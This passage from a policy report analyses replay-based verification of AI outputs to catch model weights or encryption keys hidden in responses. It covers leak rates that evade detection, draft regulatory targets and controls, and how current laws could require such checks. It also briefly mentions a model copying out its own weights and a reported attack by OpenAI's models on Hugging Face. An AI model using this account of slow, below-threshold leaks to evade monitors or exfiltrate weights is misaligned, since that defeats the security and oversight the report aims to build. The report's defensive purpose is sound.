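| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.0069 | 45.9% at 0.0182 | 100% at 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.0103 | 100% at 0.0258 | 100% at 0.0474 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.0096 | 0% at 0.0238 | 1.7% at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.0068 | 0% at 0.0165 | 0% at 0.0304 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest replays had more mismatches at wide gaps, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models aren't enough to show that this design was the cause.

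By contrast, the alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' score, which sounded at the first dangerous token, flagged nearly every honest stream. If just four of the 250 honest responses contain a dangerous token, about 98% of streams drawn from the 250 will include at least one of those four and set off the alarm.

The sequential test is the better alarm, but its 1% limit holds only if future honest traffic resembles the calibration traffic. That limit comes from the mathematics. The simulations had no false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 1,000 streams for each setting reuse the same 250 responses. A software update or a new kind of customer could change the traffic enough that the provider would have to recalibrate, with a new 1% risk each time. Monthly recalibration could raise the risk to 12% a year, and a provider with separate monitors for 100 groups of servers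 could expect up to one false alarm per calibration. If an intruder was already present during calibration, the test would treat the leak as normal.

The researchers set the limits on honest events using a calibration sample that was also small, at 125 responses. With a sample of this size, even an event that never occurred gets a limit of 5.6%, so the test will miss a leak that causes the event in 5% of responses. With 12,500 responses, the limit would fall to 0.06%. Replays take little compute, so a larger calibration sample is probably the easiest way to improve the test.

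A larger sample matters even more if the attacker uses only some of the responses. In the experiment, the attacker controlled every response in the stream. If instead 1% of responses carried stolen data, and each of them triggered an event that also occurs in 10% of honest responses, the overall rate would rise only from 10% to 10.9%. Even with the honest rate known exactly, a monitor would need about 12,000 replays to build up enough evidence. Checking 460 responses is enough to include a tampered one, but it may be far too few to prove that anything is wrong.

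### What a slow leak could take

The fastest leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.0304 bits per token and never triggered the alarm. A 1 TB model contains $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so stealing it at that rate would take about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ tokens, or about 1,050 days at the illustrative service's 250 billion tokens a day. If the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft would take about 260 days.

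A regulator should plan for a theft that takes about a year, which is possible at the ceiling of roughly 0.1 bits per token for Rinberg and colleagues' method. It shouldn't treat 1,050 days as a safe minimum, because on OLMoE-1B-7B a leak of 0.0464 bits per token escaped in more than 98% of streams, and at that rate the theft would take about 690 days. A real thief may do better than the attackers in one experiment.

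But the experiment also doesn't show that such a leak would stay hidden for 1,050 days. The 250 responses contained about 70,000 tokens, which could carry only about 270 bytes of stolen data. A provider that replayed 12,460 responses a day would finish 250 in half an hour and replay 13 million before the theft was complete. The evidence would eventually reach 200 if the leak made any of the seven events more common than its calibrated limit, but the monitor would never detect a leak that stayed below all seven limits. The published results don't show whether this leak would exceed any of them.

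No realistic sampling rate can prevent the theft of a secret as small as an encryption key. Leaking a 256-bit key takes only about 8,400 tokens at 0.0304 bits each, or 17 responses of 500 tokens. The illustrative service sends out that much text in three milliseconds. A provider that replayed 12,460 responses a day would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of checking any of the 17. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup would need only the key to open it. Providers should therefore keep such keys away from inference servers.

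### Naming a method or setting a target

A rule could require a particular method with particular settings. Compliance would be easy to check, and a small provider would know exactly what to install. But a rule written in September 2025 that required the new reproducible routines would have cut providers' throughput by more than half, and methods published since then have much less overhead. The rule might also have failed to achieve its purpose, because *Vosti* found differences in the reproducible modes of both leading serving programs.

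Fixed settings have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that limiting extreme scores well could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five, but the best way to limit them varied with the model and equipment.

The alternative is to state what the check must achieve. US rules on nuclear material that could be used in weapons already work this way. *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a licensee's statistical test to have at least a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, the sudden loss of five kilograms of the most sensitive material. The licensee must also look for trends that could reveal slower losses. It explains how it will do this in a plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves, and it must recalibrate whenever a change in its measuring system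 could affect the results.

The comparison is imperfect because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, while a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. A provider can't discover the theft by checking its inventory, so it has to test its detector with simulated leaks.

A performance target is the better choice for output verification, but the regulator should add a few fixed rules to cover weaknesses that a performance test would miss. For example, a provider could catch every simulated leak even if a real intruder could predict which responses it would check. To help small providers, the regulator could publish approved methods and presume that any provider using them correctly meets the target.

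The following draft sets out what verification under paragraph (b) of the model scope clause would have to achieve. The numbers are illustrative.

> (1) If a leak through model outputs is fast enough to copy the full weights within a year, the provider must have at least a 95% chance of detecting it before it has copied 1% of them.
>
> (2) The chance of one or more false alarms in a year must not exceed 5% across all the provider's monitors for the model and every recalibration.
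>
> (3) The provider must randomly choose which responses to check, and its inference servers must not be able to predict or influence the choice.
>
> (4) The provider must calibrate its checks on servers it has independent grounds to trust, and recalibrate after any change that could affect the rate of benign mismatches.
>
> (5) Before relying on a method, and at least once a year afterwards, the provider must test it on honest traffic and on simulated leaks at several speeds, including leaks by an attacker who knows the seed.

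Checks for customers need a separate target because they are meant to detect substitution of a cheaper model, not theft of the weights. A reasonable target would be a 99% chance of detecting, within 14 days, a provider that substitutes another model in 10% of its responses. The chance of wrongly failing an honest provider should be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Guo and colleagues' audit would meet both requirements if its false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, but not if it is 6 in 100,000.

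For the illustrative service, a theft that takes a year requires a leak of about 0.088 bits per token. The provider would have to detect it within four days, before 10 GB had leaked. At 12,460 replays a day, that allows about 45,000 replays. The sequential test caught slightly faster leaks within a few dozen responses when the attacker lacked the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues didn't test an attacker with the seed at that speed, so the target looks achievable but is unproven.

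The target also becomes stricter as traffic grows, but a fixed method would not become more sensitive. The provider of the 200,000-processor cluster would send out nearly 140 times as much text, so it would have to detect leaks of about 0.0006 bits per token, less than a tenth of the rate of the slowest leak in the experiment. It would probably have to make its outputs exactly reproducible or send out less text.

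## Fitting output checks into a weight-security standard

A check that performs well in tests can still fail in use if an intruder can edit the logs it relies on or predict which responses it will sample. Output verification therefore needs to be part of a wider security standard. The main standards for protecting weights don't include replays, so a drafter has to work out where replays fit among the existing controls.

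### The standards a rule could cite

The natural starting point for a weight-security standard is RAND's 2024 report, which introduced the five security levels. But RAND didn't write the report as a standard, and many of its figures are only examples. RAND also calls its 2026 framework for AI know-how "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive".

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier laboratories, published a preliminary version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it repeats selected controls and adds stricter settings and guidance. Each requirement has a reference number, which makes the standard easier to cite than RAND's report. But this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings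 and new chips. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is meant to protect against attackers with up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

The table compares RAND's measures for SL3 and SL4 with the task force's draft for SL5. SL4 also includes everything listed under SL3.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | At most 20 people can copy the weights; 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network | Delayed review of sensitive actions; special hardware for outside connections | Two people approve each sensitive operation on the weights |
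| Networks | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Isolated weight storage | No outside connections; weights in separate enclaves |
| Staff | Background checks, repeated every six months for people with access | Occasional integrity tests | Five clearance tiers; two people present in secure areas |
| Hardware | Suppliers reviewed for security | Audited hardware; trusted execution environments when available | AI processors that attest to their software and resist tampering |
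| Egress | Researchers' programs can send out less than 1% of the weights' size a year | Limits enforced by hardware | Hardware cap on each enclave, at a level not yet decided |
| Outputs | Alerts for unusual traffic, including unreadable text | Detection of adversarial outputs; "output reconstruction" | Monitoring for steganography, with no method named |

RAND puts the two SL4 output measures in a category of AI-specific defences that it considers less reliable than most of the measures it lists. The measure most similar to a replay is among the SL3 monitoring measures. RAND recommends keeping a read-only "gold image" of all the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing the software in use with it to detect changes. A replay extends this check to the software's output.

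The SL5 draft's mention of steganography comes from NIST's catalogue. Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, lists monitoring for steganography as one possible technique and requires regular exfiltration tests. A rule could attach output verification to this control today, but the rule would need a performance target, because a provider might otherwise run a crude text filter and claim to comply.

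NIST is writing overlays specifically for AI and plans to cover five uses, with one overlay for developers. The project is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By late October, NIST had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which includes systems that assess loan applications. The outline (NIST, 2026) is written for organisations that already have the catalogue's moderate-impact controls, while the SL5 Task Force plans to build on a much stricter defence baseline. NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays, though a law or contract could make them binding. The overlay that matters most for weights doesn't exist yet.

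A defence contract could cite the US Department of Defense's guide to tailoring security controls for AI systems. The nearest European equivalent is the security goal that developers should set under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

For now, a drafter could use RAND's levels to describe the attackers a provider must withstand and SP 800-53 to specify the controls. The SL5 draft is a useful template for the wording, but few of its requirements would suit a company serving the public today.

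### What laboratories say they meet

Anthropic has described its position in the most detail. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, whose security measures protect weights against "non-state threat actors". According to Anthropic, these measures include limits on outbound network traffic, two-person approval for sensitive actions, and controls on software changes. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company has committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic presents some stronger measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, although earlier versions of its policy committed the company to some of them.

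ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names but different requirements. SL3 should stop insiders, but Anthropic has conceded that its ASL-3 safeguards don't cover sophisticated ones. A contract that required "level 3 security" could lead to a dispute about which scale applied. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer is secure enough against states using unknown software flaws, then none has reached SL4, which is consistent with the disputed RAND assessments.

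OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires "appropriate security controls" for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, but an auditor would need a more specific requirement to test.

Company policies also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A contract that relies on such a policy should name the version. Otherwise, the company could change its obligations by editing its own document.

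### How egress limits work in practice

How much protection an egress limit like Anthropic's gives depends on the number, and on what it counts.

RAND's SL3 example shows how this can go wrong. It suggests letting approved researchers run any program on the weights as long as total output stays below, say, 1% of the weights' size a year. It suggests a limit of 400 KB an hour, which comes to 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. But it also suggests monthly quotas of 1 GB for each researcher, with up to 50 accounts. Fully used, those quotas would allow 600 GB of output a year, or 60% of the model. A thief who controlled all the accounts and compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could take the whole model in five months. A rule should therefore set one total for the whole system and let the provider divide it among users.

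The total should also be based on the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights. RAND recommends assuming that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their size in memory, because a thief could compress them or take only part of the model. For a 1 TB model, the effective size would be at most 100 GB, so a 1% annual limit would be at most 1 GB.

These limits apply to researchers. For the public service, RAND's SL3 measures restrict the interface to text input and token output, and cap how fast each account can use it. The account cap does little to stop an intruder on the server, who can spread stolen data across many accounts.

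### Why isolation leaves a gap

A developer can put tight limits on a model that it uses only internally. To make stealing a 1 TB model take ten years, even if the thief compressed it to a quarter of its size, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 68 MB a day. Under that cap, 1,000 researchers could each receive about 13,000 words a day, which might be enough if the model did most of its work inside the isolated network. The illustrative public service sends out 1,000 GB a day, nearly 15,000 times as much.

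The SL5 draft avoids the problem by excluding public services. Its main use case is a laboratory whose models are worth more for internal research than for sale. Weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas with a hardware cap on outgoing data. The task force acknowledges that the cap assumes outputs much smaller than the weights, and says a developer needs "alternative controls" if that isn't true. RAND similarly would keep weights completely isolated at SL5 except for production use, and it said serving customers at that level would require more research.

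Encryption, walls and vetted staff can stop many thefts, but they can't stop a response from reaching the customer. If an intruder has already altered the response to include stolen data, that data will go out with the text.

The provider can still reduce how much text leaves the secure boundary. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's "thinking", the intermediate text that many models write before an answer, and sending only the answer. A replay would need the removed text, because the model used it to produce the answer. That text would have to stay in the log, inside the secure boundary, and the replay would have to check it too.

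Rinberg and colleagues present output verification as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. The first claim is reasonable for a public service, because replays address a gap that SL4's output limits can't close without cutting off customers. But a provider at SL3 that added replays would still need the other SL4 measures to reach that level, including isolated storage, hardware protection for its logs and security staff with experience of state attackers.

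The claim about SL5 is weaker when it comes to theft, because a system that meets the draft standard sends nothing to the public. But the standard also aims to protect the integrity of models and research, and an intruder who secretly altered a model's answers could sabotage months of work. Replaying a sample of those answers would help reveal the tampering. A standard should therefore require output verification for heavily used public services at SL4 and treat it as an optional integrity check for internal systems at SL5.

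### Turning trust assumptions into controls

Rinberg and colleagues' limit on stolen data depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. The following draft turns those assumptions into controls an auditor can test, with numbers that suit the illustrative service.

> (1) The provider must run replays on a server that administrators of its inference servers can't access or change.  
> (2) A device outside the inference servers must record every response as it leaves, with its prompt, seed, settings and software version, and sign each record.  
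> (3) The device must block any response that doesn't answer a recorded request.  
> (4) The provider must choose which responses to check after the device has recorded them, using random numbers that the inference servers can't see or influence.  
> (5) A trusted machine must generate a new seed for each request. Neither the customer nor the inference server may choose it, and the provider must limit and log repeated attempts to generate a response.  
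> (6) The verification server may send out only its results, and hardware must limit its output to 25 MB a day.  
> (7) The provider must complete each check within ten minutes of sending the response.

The isolation in (1) can range from separate accounts to a machine with almost no network connection. Rinberg and colleagues note that the verification server can use simple, slow software because it doesn't have to keep up with customer requests. This makes its code easier to inspect. An auditor can compare that code with the approved version and check whether anyone has administrative access to both systems.

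For the log in (2), Rinberg and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. The system hashes every record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash is left. Changing any record changes this final hash. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they receive, so an intruder would have to break into all of them to hide an edit.

A Merkle tree can't show that the device recorded everything, so the auditor should measure how much text crossed the network boundary and compare it with the log. A gap of just 1% of the illustrative service's daily traffic would be 10 GB, or 1% of the model, which is the most a thief could take before detection under the draft performance target.

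The pairing rule in (3) prevents a server from sending out data that nobody requested. An auditor can test it by trying to send unrequested data from inside. An accomplice can still open an account and make requests, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the rule with identity checks on customers.

An auditor can test the sampling in (4) by checking whether the selected responses cover every server, type of customer and time of day in proportion to traffic. If a busy server never appears in the sample, someone may have interfered with the selection.

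Seeds need as much protection as logs. Rinberg and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether customers may choose them. Its main threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, but an appendix assumes they can't. The draft follows the appendix, which is stricter. An auditor can compare the number of seeds issued with the number of responses sent. If the trusted machine issued 1.1 million seeds for one million responses, the provider should be able to explain the other 100,000.

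The limit in (6) is easy to meet because the results are so small. A pass or fail for each of 12,460 daily replays takes about 1.6 KB, and even a four-byte score for each of 500 tokens per response would take only 25 MB a day. At that rate, stealing the 1 TB model through the verification server would take about 110 years, or 27 if the thief compressed it to a quarter of its size. An encryption key would still fit into a single day's results, so the key that unlocks the verification server's copy of the model should not unlock any other copy.

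The deadline in (7) deals with the fastest leaks. If a thief filled every response with stolen data, 10 GB would leave in a little over 14 minutes, and a provider that ran its replays overnight could lose the whole model before they ran. Rinberg and colleagues suggest connecting the verification server to the rest of the system only at limited times, but that would conflict with the deadline. A one-way link would solve the problem by letting logs flow in continuously while hardware blocked everything except the results from flowing out.

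A replay checks only the text, so it also depends on an intruder being unable to signal in other ways, such as by varying how quickly the server responds. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and in standard lengths. RAND requires constant inference time only at SL5, perhaps because a provider would have to slow its quick replies to match the slow ones, and customers would notice.

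### A second copy of the weights

The verification server needs a complete copy of the model. RAND's SL3 measures allow new copies if several people approve them, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. A large service already keeps copies on many inference servers, so one more doesn't add much risk. The verification server is easier to defend than the inference servers because it doesn't handle requests from the public.

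However, the server has to read the public's prompts, and an attacker may have written some of them to exploit a flaw in the server's software. The SL5 draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it before it enters a secure network. A provider could do the same with logs. If the screen rejects a sampled response, the provider should count it as an unresolved check and investigate. Dropping such samples would give an intruder an incentive to make responses fail the screen.

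It is harder to decide how much the verification server should differ from the servers it checks. Rinberg and colleagues want it to have an independent basis for trust, so that one break-in doesn't compromise both. But benign mismatches are more common when the two machines run different software, so greater independence can make the check less sensitive.

The best compromise is probably to use the same calculation software on both sides but separate administrators, accounts and networks. A flaw in the shared software could affect both systems, so the provider could replay a small part of the sample on a second server with different software. This would require another machine and another copy of the weights.

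Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a provider that can't maintain a separate system could use a version of the code from before the intrusion, which is cheaper. This works only if the provider knows when the intrusion began, and the old code may lack recent security fixes.

### Stores of users' conversations

Random checks expose few conversations. The illustrative service would replay about one message in 40,000, so a customer who sent 20 messages a day would have about a one in six chance of having any of them replayed in a year. The log poses a larger privacy risk because it records all 500 million messages a day so that any of them can be selected. A thief who couldn't get the weights might steal the log instead.

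The provider could select responses for the sample as it sends them and delete the rest. It would then store about 12,460 responses a day, along with the conversations that led to them. But investigators would have almost nothing to examine after an alarm. They might know that a server had leaked data but not which customers had received it.

It would be better for the provider to keep the full log, encrypted, for a week and then delete the text of every response that isn't in the sample or under investigation. If the provider detected a theft that would take a year within the four days that the draft performance target allows, a week's log would usually cover the theft from its beginning. The responses would take up about 7 TB, and the prompts might take up much more. The provider could keep hashes of the deleted messages, about 16 GB a day, to show that nobody had altered the log. It should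 compute them with a secret key, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by hashing likely guesses.

If a provider has promised a customer not to store conversations, it could hold each one in memory just long enough to check it. It could not investigate those conversations later, but exempting the customer from checks would be worse, because an intruder could then use that customer's traffic freely.

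Most checks don't require anyone to read the text. The verification server can report scores and positions, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change at regular intervals. Staff would look more closely only when a count passed a set limit. This protects customers from casual inspection, but it makes slow leaks harder to trace, because the provider can't easily connect one period's pseudonyms with the next. A rule could let two senior employees jointly authorise linking the pseudonyms after an alarm.

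### Outside staff

An auditor who operates the verification server gains access to the weights, which conflicts with RAND's measures. At SL3, no third-party service may have such access. The SL5 draft allows visitors into secure areas, but an employee with the highest clearance must escort them and the developer must log everything they do.

The auditor can test the verification server without access to the weights. It could prepare altered responses, have the provider mix them secretly into the server's input, and see how many the server flags. The provider would know that a test was under way but not which responses were false. The test would also count towards the exfiltration tests in SC-7(10). It wouldn't prove that the provider used the server properly on other days, so the auditor would also need signed records of every result.

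If a regulator wants its own auditors to run the replays, they could work on the provider's premises and go through the same vetting as the provider's staff. This would take longer and limit the choice of auditors. It could also compromise their independence, because the provider could reject someone it expected to be strict. A government could do the vetting instead. The SL5 Task Force has left open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5.

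Auditors who never see the weights may still learn valuable secrets about how the provider runs its model. RAND points out that a person can learn some of these secrets by looking at a screen. The provider could show auditors only test results and the parts of the code that affect the check, but each restriction would leave auditors with more to take on trust.

### Software changes

Good security requires frequent updates, and the provider must recalibrate its check after any update that changes how a model rounds its calculations. RAND's SL3 measures give a provider seven days to install critical security updates on production systems. If each calibration carries a 1% risk of a false alarm, weekly recalibration would create up to a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

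To stay within the draft target of 5% a year, the provider would have to reduce the risk to about 0.1% per calibration. This would mean raising the alarm threshold in the sequential test from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues from 200 to about 2,000. Because the evidence multiplies during a steady leak, reaching the higher threshold would take only about 40% more responses. The provider would also need a larger sample of honest traffic to calibrate the test.

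Most updates shouldn't require any of this. A fix to the login system, for example, doesn't affect the model's calculations. To test an update, a provider can replay a few thousand saved responses before and after it and see whether the scores change. If they do, the provider can install the new software on a few freshly wiped machines from the gold image, calibrate there, and then update the rest. For a short time it would have to run two versions of the check, one for each group of servers.

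If an urgent security fix leaves no time for calibration, the provider should install it anyway, because an open security flaw is more dangerous than a few days of unreliable replays. A rule could allow the provider to operate without calibration for up to seven days if it keeps the full log and checks it afterwards. During that time, the provider should lower its egress limit as far as customers can tolerate.

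### Whether output checks can replace another control

Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme isn't enough on its own, and RAND's rules on layered defence help explain why. RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each should remain secure even if all the others fail. Output verification doesn't meet that definition, because it will miss the theft if an intruder can alter the log or send data through an unmonitored connection. A provider shouldn't be able to count it as one of the required layers.

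Output checks can't replace an egress limit either, even one too high to prevent theft. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could move the 1 TB model in 80 seconds, before most replays had finished. A cap set 20% above the illustrative service's normal traffic would stretch the theft to 20 hours, giving the checks time to work.

Simple filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable text are also worth keeping. Rinberg and colleagues consider these filters easy to evade, but they can examine every response before it is sent and might detect a careless thief within seconds, whereas replays cover a small sample afterwards.

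Output verification could reasonably justify a higher egress limit. The SL5 draft already calls for alternative controls when a model's outputs aren't small compared with its weights, and a public service can't operate under a cap of 68 MB a day. A standard could include this exception:

> A provider may set a higher egress limit for public responses if it shows that the limit and its output checks together meet the leakage target. If the checks stop working, the provider must return to the lower limit within seven days or stop serving the model. Output checks must not replace access controls, network isolation, filters on outgoing traffic or the egress limit.

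## What existing laws require and where an output check could be added

A security standard is binding only when a law or contract refers to it. California, New York and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to address weight security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most other frameworks do too. But California, New York and the EU don't require output verification. According to Ansari, the EU AI Act and two other schemes that set thresholds for training compute impose no obligations on inference at all.

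### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

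The developer must then comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The Act sets no minimum level of security. A developer could accurately describe weak protection and follow that description without breaking any rule. It could also weaken a published plan, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, though it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. If a developer described an output check, the public would probably never see the thresholds.

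The word "unreleased" could cause a dispute. A developer might argue that it has already released a closed model because customers can query it, even though the weights are still secret. The better reading is that the clause still applies, because "unreleased" describes the weights and the Act has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. An amendment could settle the matter by referring to weights that the developer has not made public.

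SB 53 also applies only to companies that train models. A cloud host that serves someone else's closed model holds a full copy of the weights but has no duty under this clause unless it has trained its own frontier model.

An output check would fit the clause well, because a replay can expose altered weights on a server as well as weights hidden in responses. A developer could promise replays in its framework today, and the promise would be binding. The legislature would have to amend the Act to require replays of every large developer, because the Act gives no state agency the power to add subjects to the list. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and developers that the Act covers.

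Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final Act does not require them.

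*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach of having companies design their own practices and disclose evidence that the government can check. It also says California needs to get better at checking that evidence. Output verification would help because it would create signed, dated records that the attorney general could demand.

### New York and Illinois

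New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds and wording on unreleased weights as SB 53.

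New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. The sentence "we monitor outputs for signs of theft" might be enough under California's law, but a developer would have more trouble defending it in New York. New York's maximum penalty also rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may issue regulations to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could probably require developers to report whether they verify outputs, how many they check, and how much data a thief could take before an alarm went off.

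The office would have weaker legal authority to order developers to run the checks. The Act requires them to describe and follow their security practices, but it doesn't prescribe any. A developer ordered to install a verification server could reasonably argue that only the legislature can impose that requirement.

The original bill, which the New York State Senate also publishes, had a useful requirement that the amended text lacks. A developer or a third party had to be able to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its safety protocol. A promise to check 12,460 outputs a day would meet that requirement, but a promise to check outputs "regularly" would not, because nobody could tell when the developer had broken it.

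Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, with the same maximum penalties as New York's. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From the same date, large developers must publish frameworks that cover how they secure models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

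The auditors will assess a developer's internal controls as well as its compliance with the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A replay system is the kind of internal control that an auditor could test, but the provisions on security practices let the developer decide whether to build one.

### The EU's security goal

The EU AI Act's safety requirements start at $10^{25}$ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out steps a developer can take to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

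Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it will protect its models against. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers that aren't states, and "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the models can do now and what the developer expects them to do later. Measure 6.2 then requires "appropriate security mitigations" to meet the goal.

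A signatory therefore can't choose to defend against only amateurs, as a developer in California could. The minimum is similar to RAND's SL3, which should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. But neither measure mentions output verification, and signatories choose their own mitigations.

The Code may already require some defence against data hidden in outputs, because its goal is defined by the type of attacker, whatever route they use. A criminal gang that took over an inference server would be a non-state attacker however it got the weights out. If a developer had secured every easier route but left outputs unmonitored, it would be hard to call its mitigations "appropriate". The developer could reply that nobody has documented output checks on the live traffic of a frontier model, so a competent security team needn't have them yet. That is a good reply today, but it won't be once one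 large developer reports running such checks.

The Code's security appendix treats a model as an insider threat if it copies out its own weights. Replays would help if the model changed how its server picked tokens, but not if it sent the weights out in its normal output, so a signatory would also need isolation and egress limits.

The simplest amendment would add output verification for heavily used services, with a performance target, to the Code's security appendix. This would also affect companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta. They have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's. A company with no output check would have to explain what it does instead.

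### Federal testing and export controls

In August 2026 the White House met with technology companies to review a voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt open-weight models, citing three people who described it. The White House had not published the text by then.

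This vetting mainly concerns what a model can do, so it isn't an obvious place for a weight-security rule. But output verification could help show whether customers later receive the model that the government tested. A company might compress the model after the test or replace it with an update. If the testers recorded a hash of the weights, the developer could replay a sample of its public responses on the tested version and report the results. The EU could add the same step, because its Code expects independent evaluators to examine most new frontier models.

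Exempting open models makes sense for weight security, but it also excludes the services whose outputs outsiders can check most easily.

Export controls have come closer to regulating weight security directly. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights and tied those exports to security conditions. The department said in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Its later restrictions, including a rule from November 2026, concern chips.

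A chip licence could still include an output check. If an American company serves its closed model from a foreign data centre whose chips need a licence, the licence could require the company to replay a sample of the foreign servers' responses on a verification server in the United States.

But replays would not detect a host that copied the weights directly from its own disks. That is probably the greater danger abroad, because the host controls the building. The licence should therefore put conditions on storage and access, and add replays only once those are in place.

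### Laws against misleading customers

The laws on frontier models do little to stop a provider from selling one model and serving another. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the numerical precision at which they serve it. Most companies that host open-weight models fall outside these laws because they haven't trained a frontier model.

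General consumer law may already cover a host that advertises a full-precision model but secretly serves a compressed one. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can seek $2,500 for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Such a host could plausibly be breaking this law, and if a court counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a violation, the penalty could reach $25 million.

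In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack its models had carried out on Hugging Face in July. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials had said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident.

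Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. By a similar argument, if a provider advertised that it verified its outputs but had stopped running the checks, the state could sue without any new AI law.

Consumer law already prohibits providers from deceptively swapping models, but a violation would be hard to prove. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A regulator that struggles to get records about a well-known attack will find it even harder to prove that a provider swapped models on one request in ten. The useful addition is therefore a duty to keep records, like the one in paragraph (c) of the model scope clause.

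The table lists a small change that would add an output check to each measure.

| Measure | Status | Weight security | Change that would add an output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers publish and follow their own practices | The legislature adds output checks to the framework's subjects |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but "in detail" | The new office requires reports on checks, or the legislature requires the checks |
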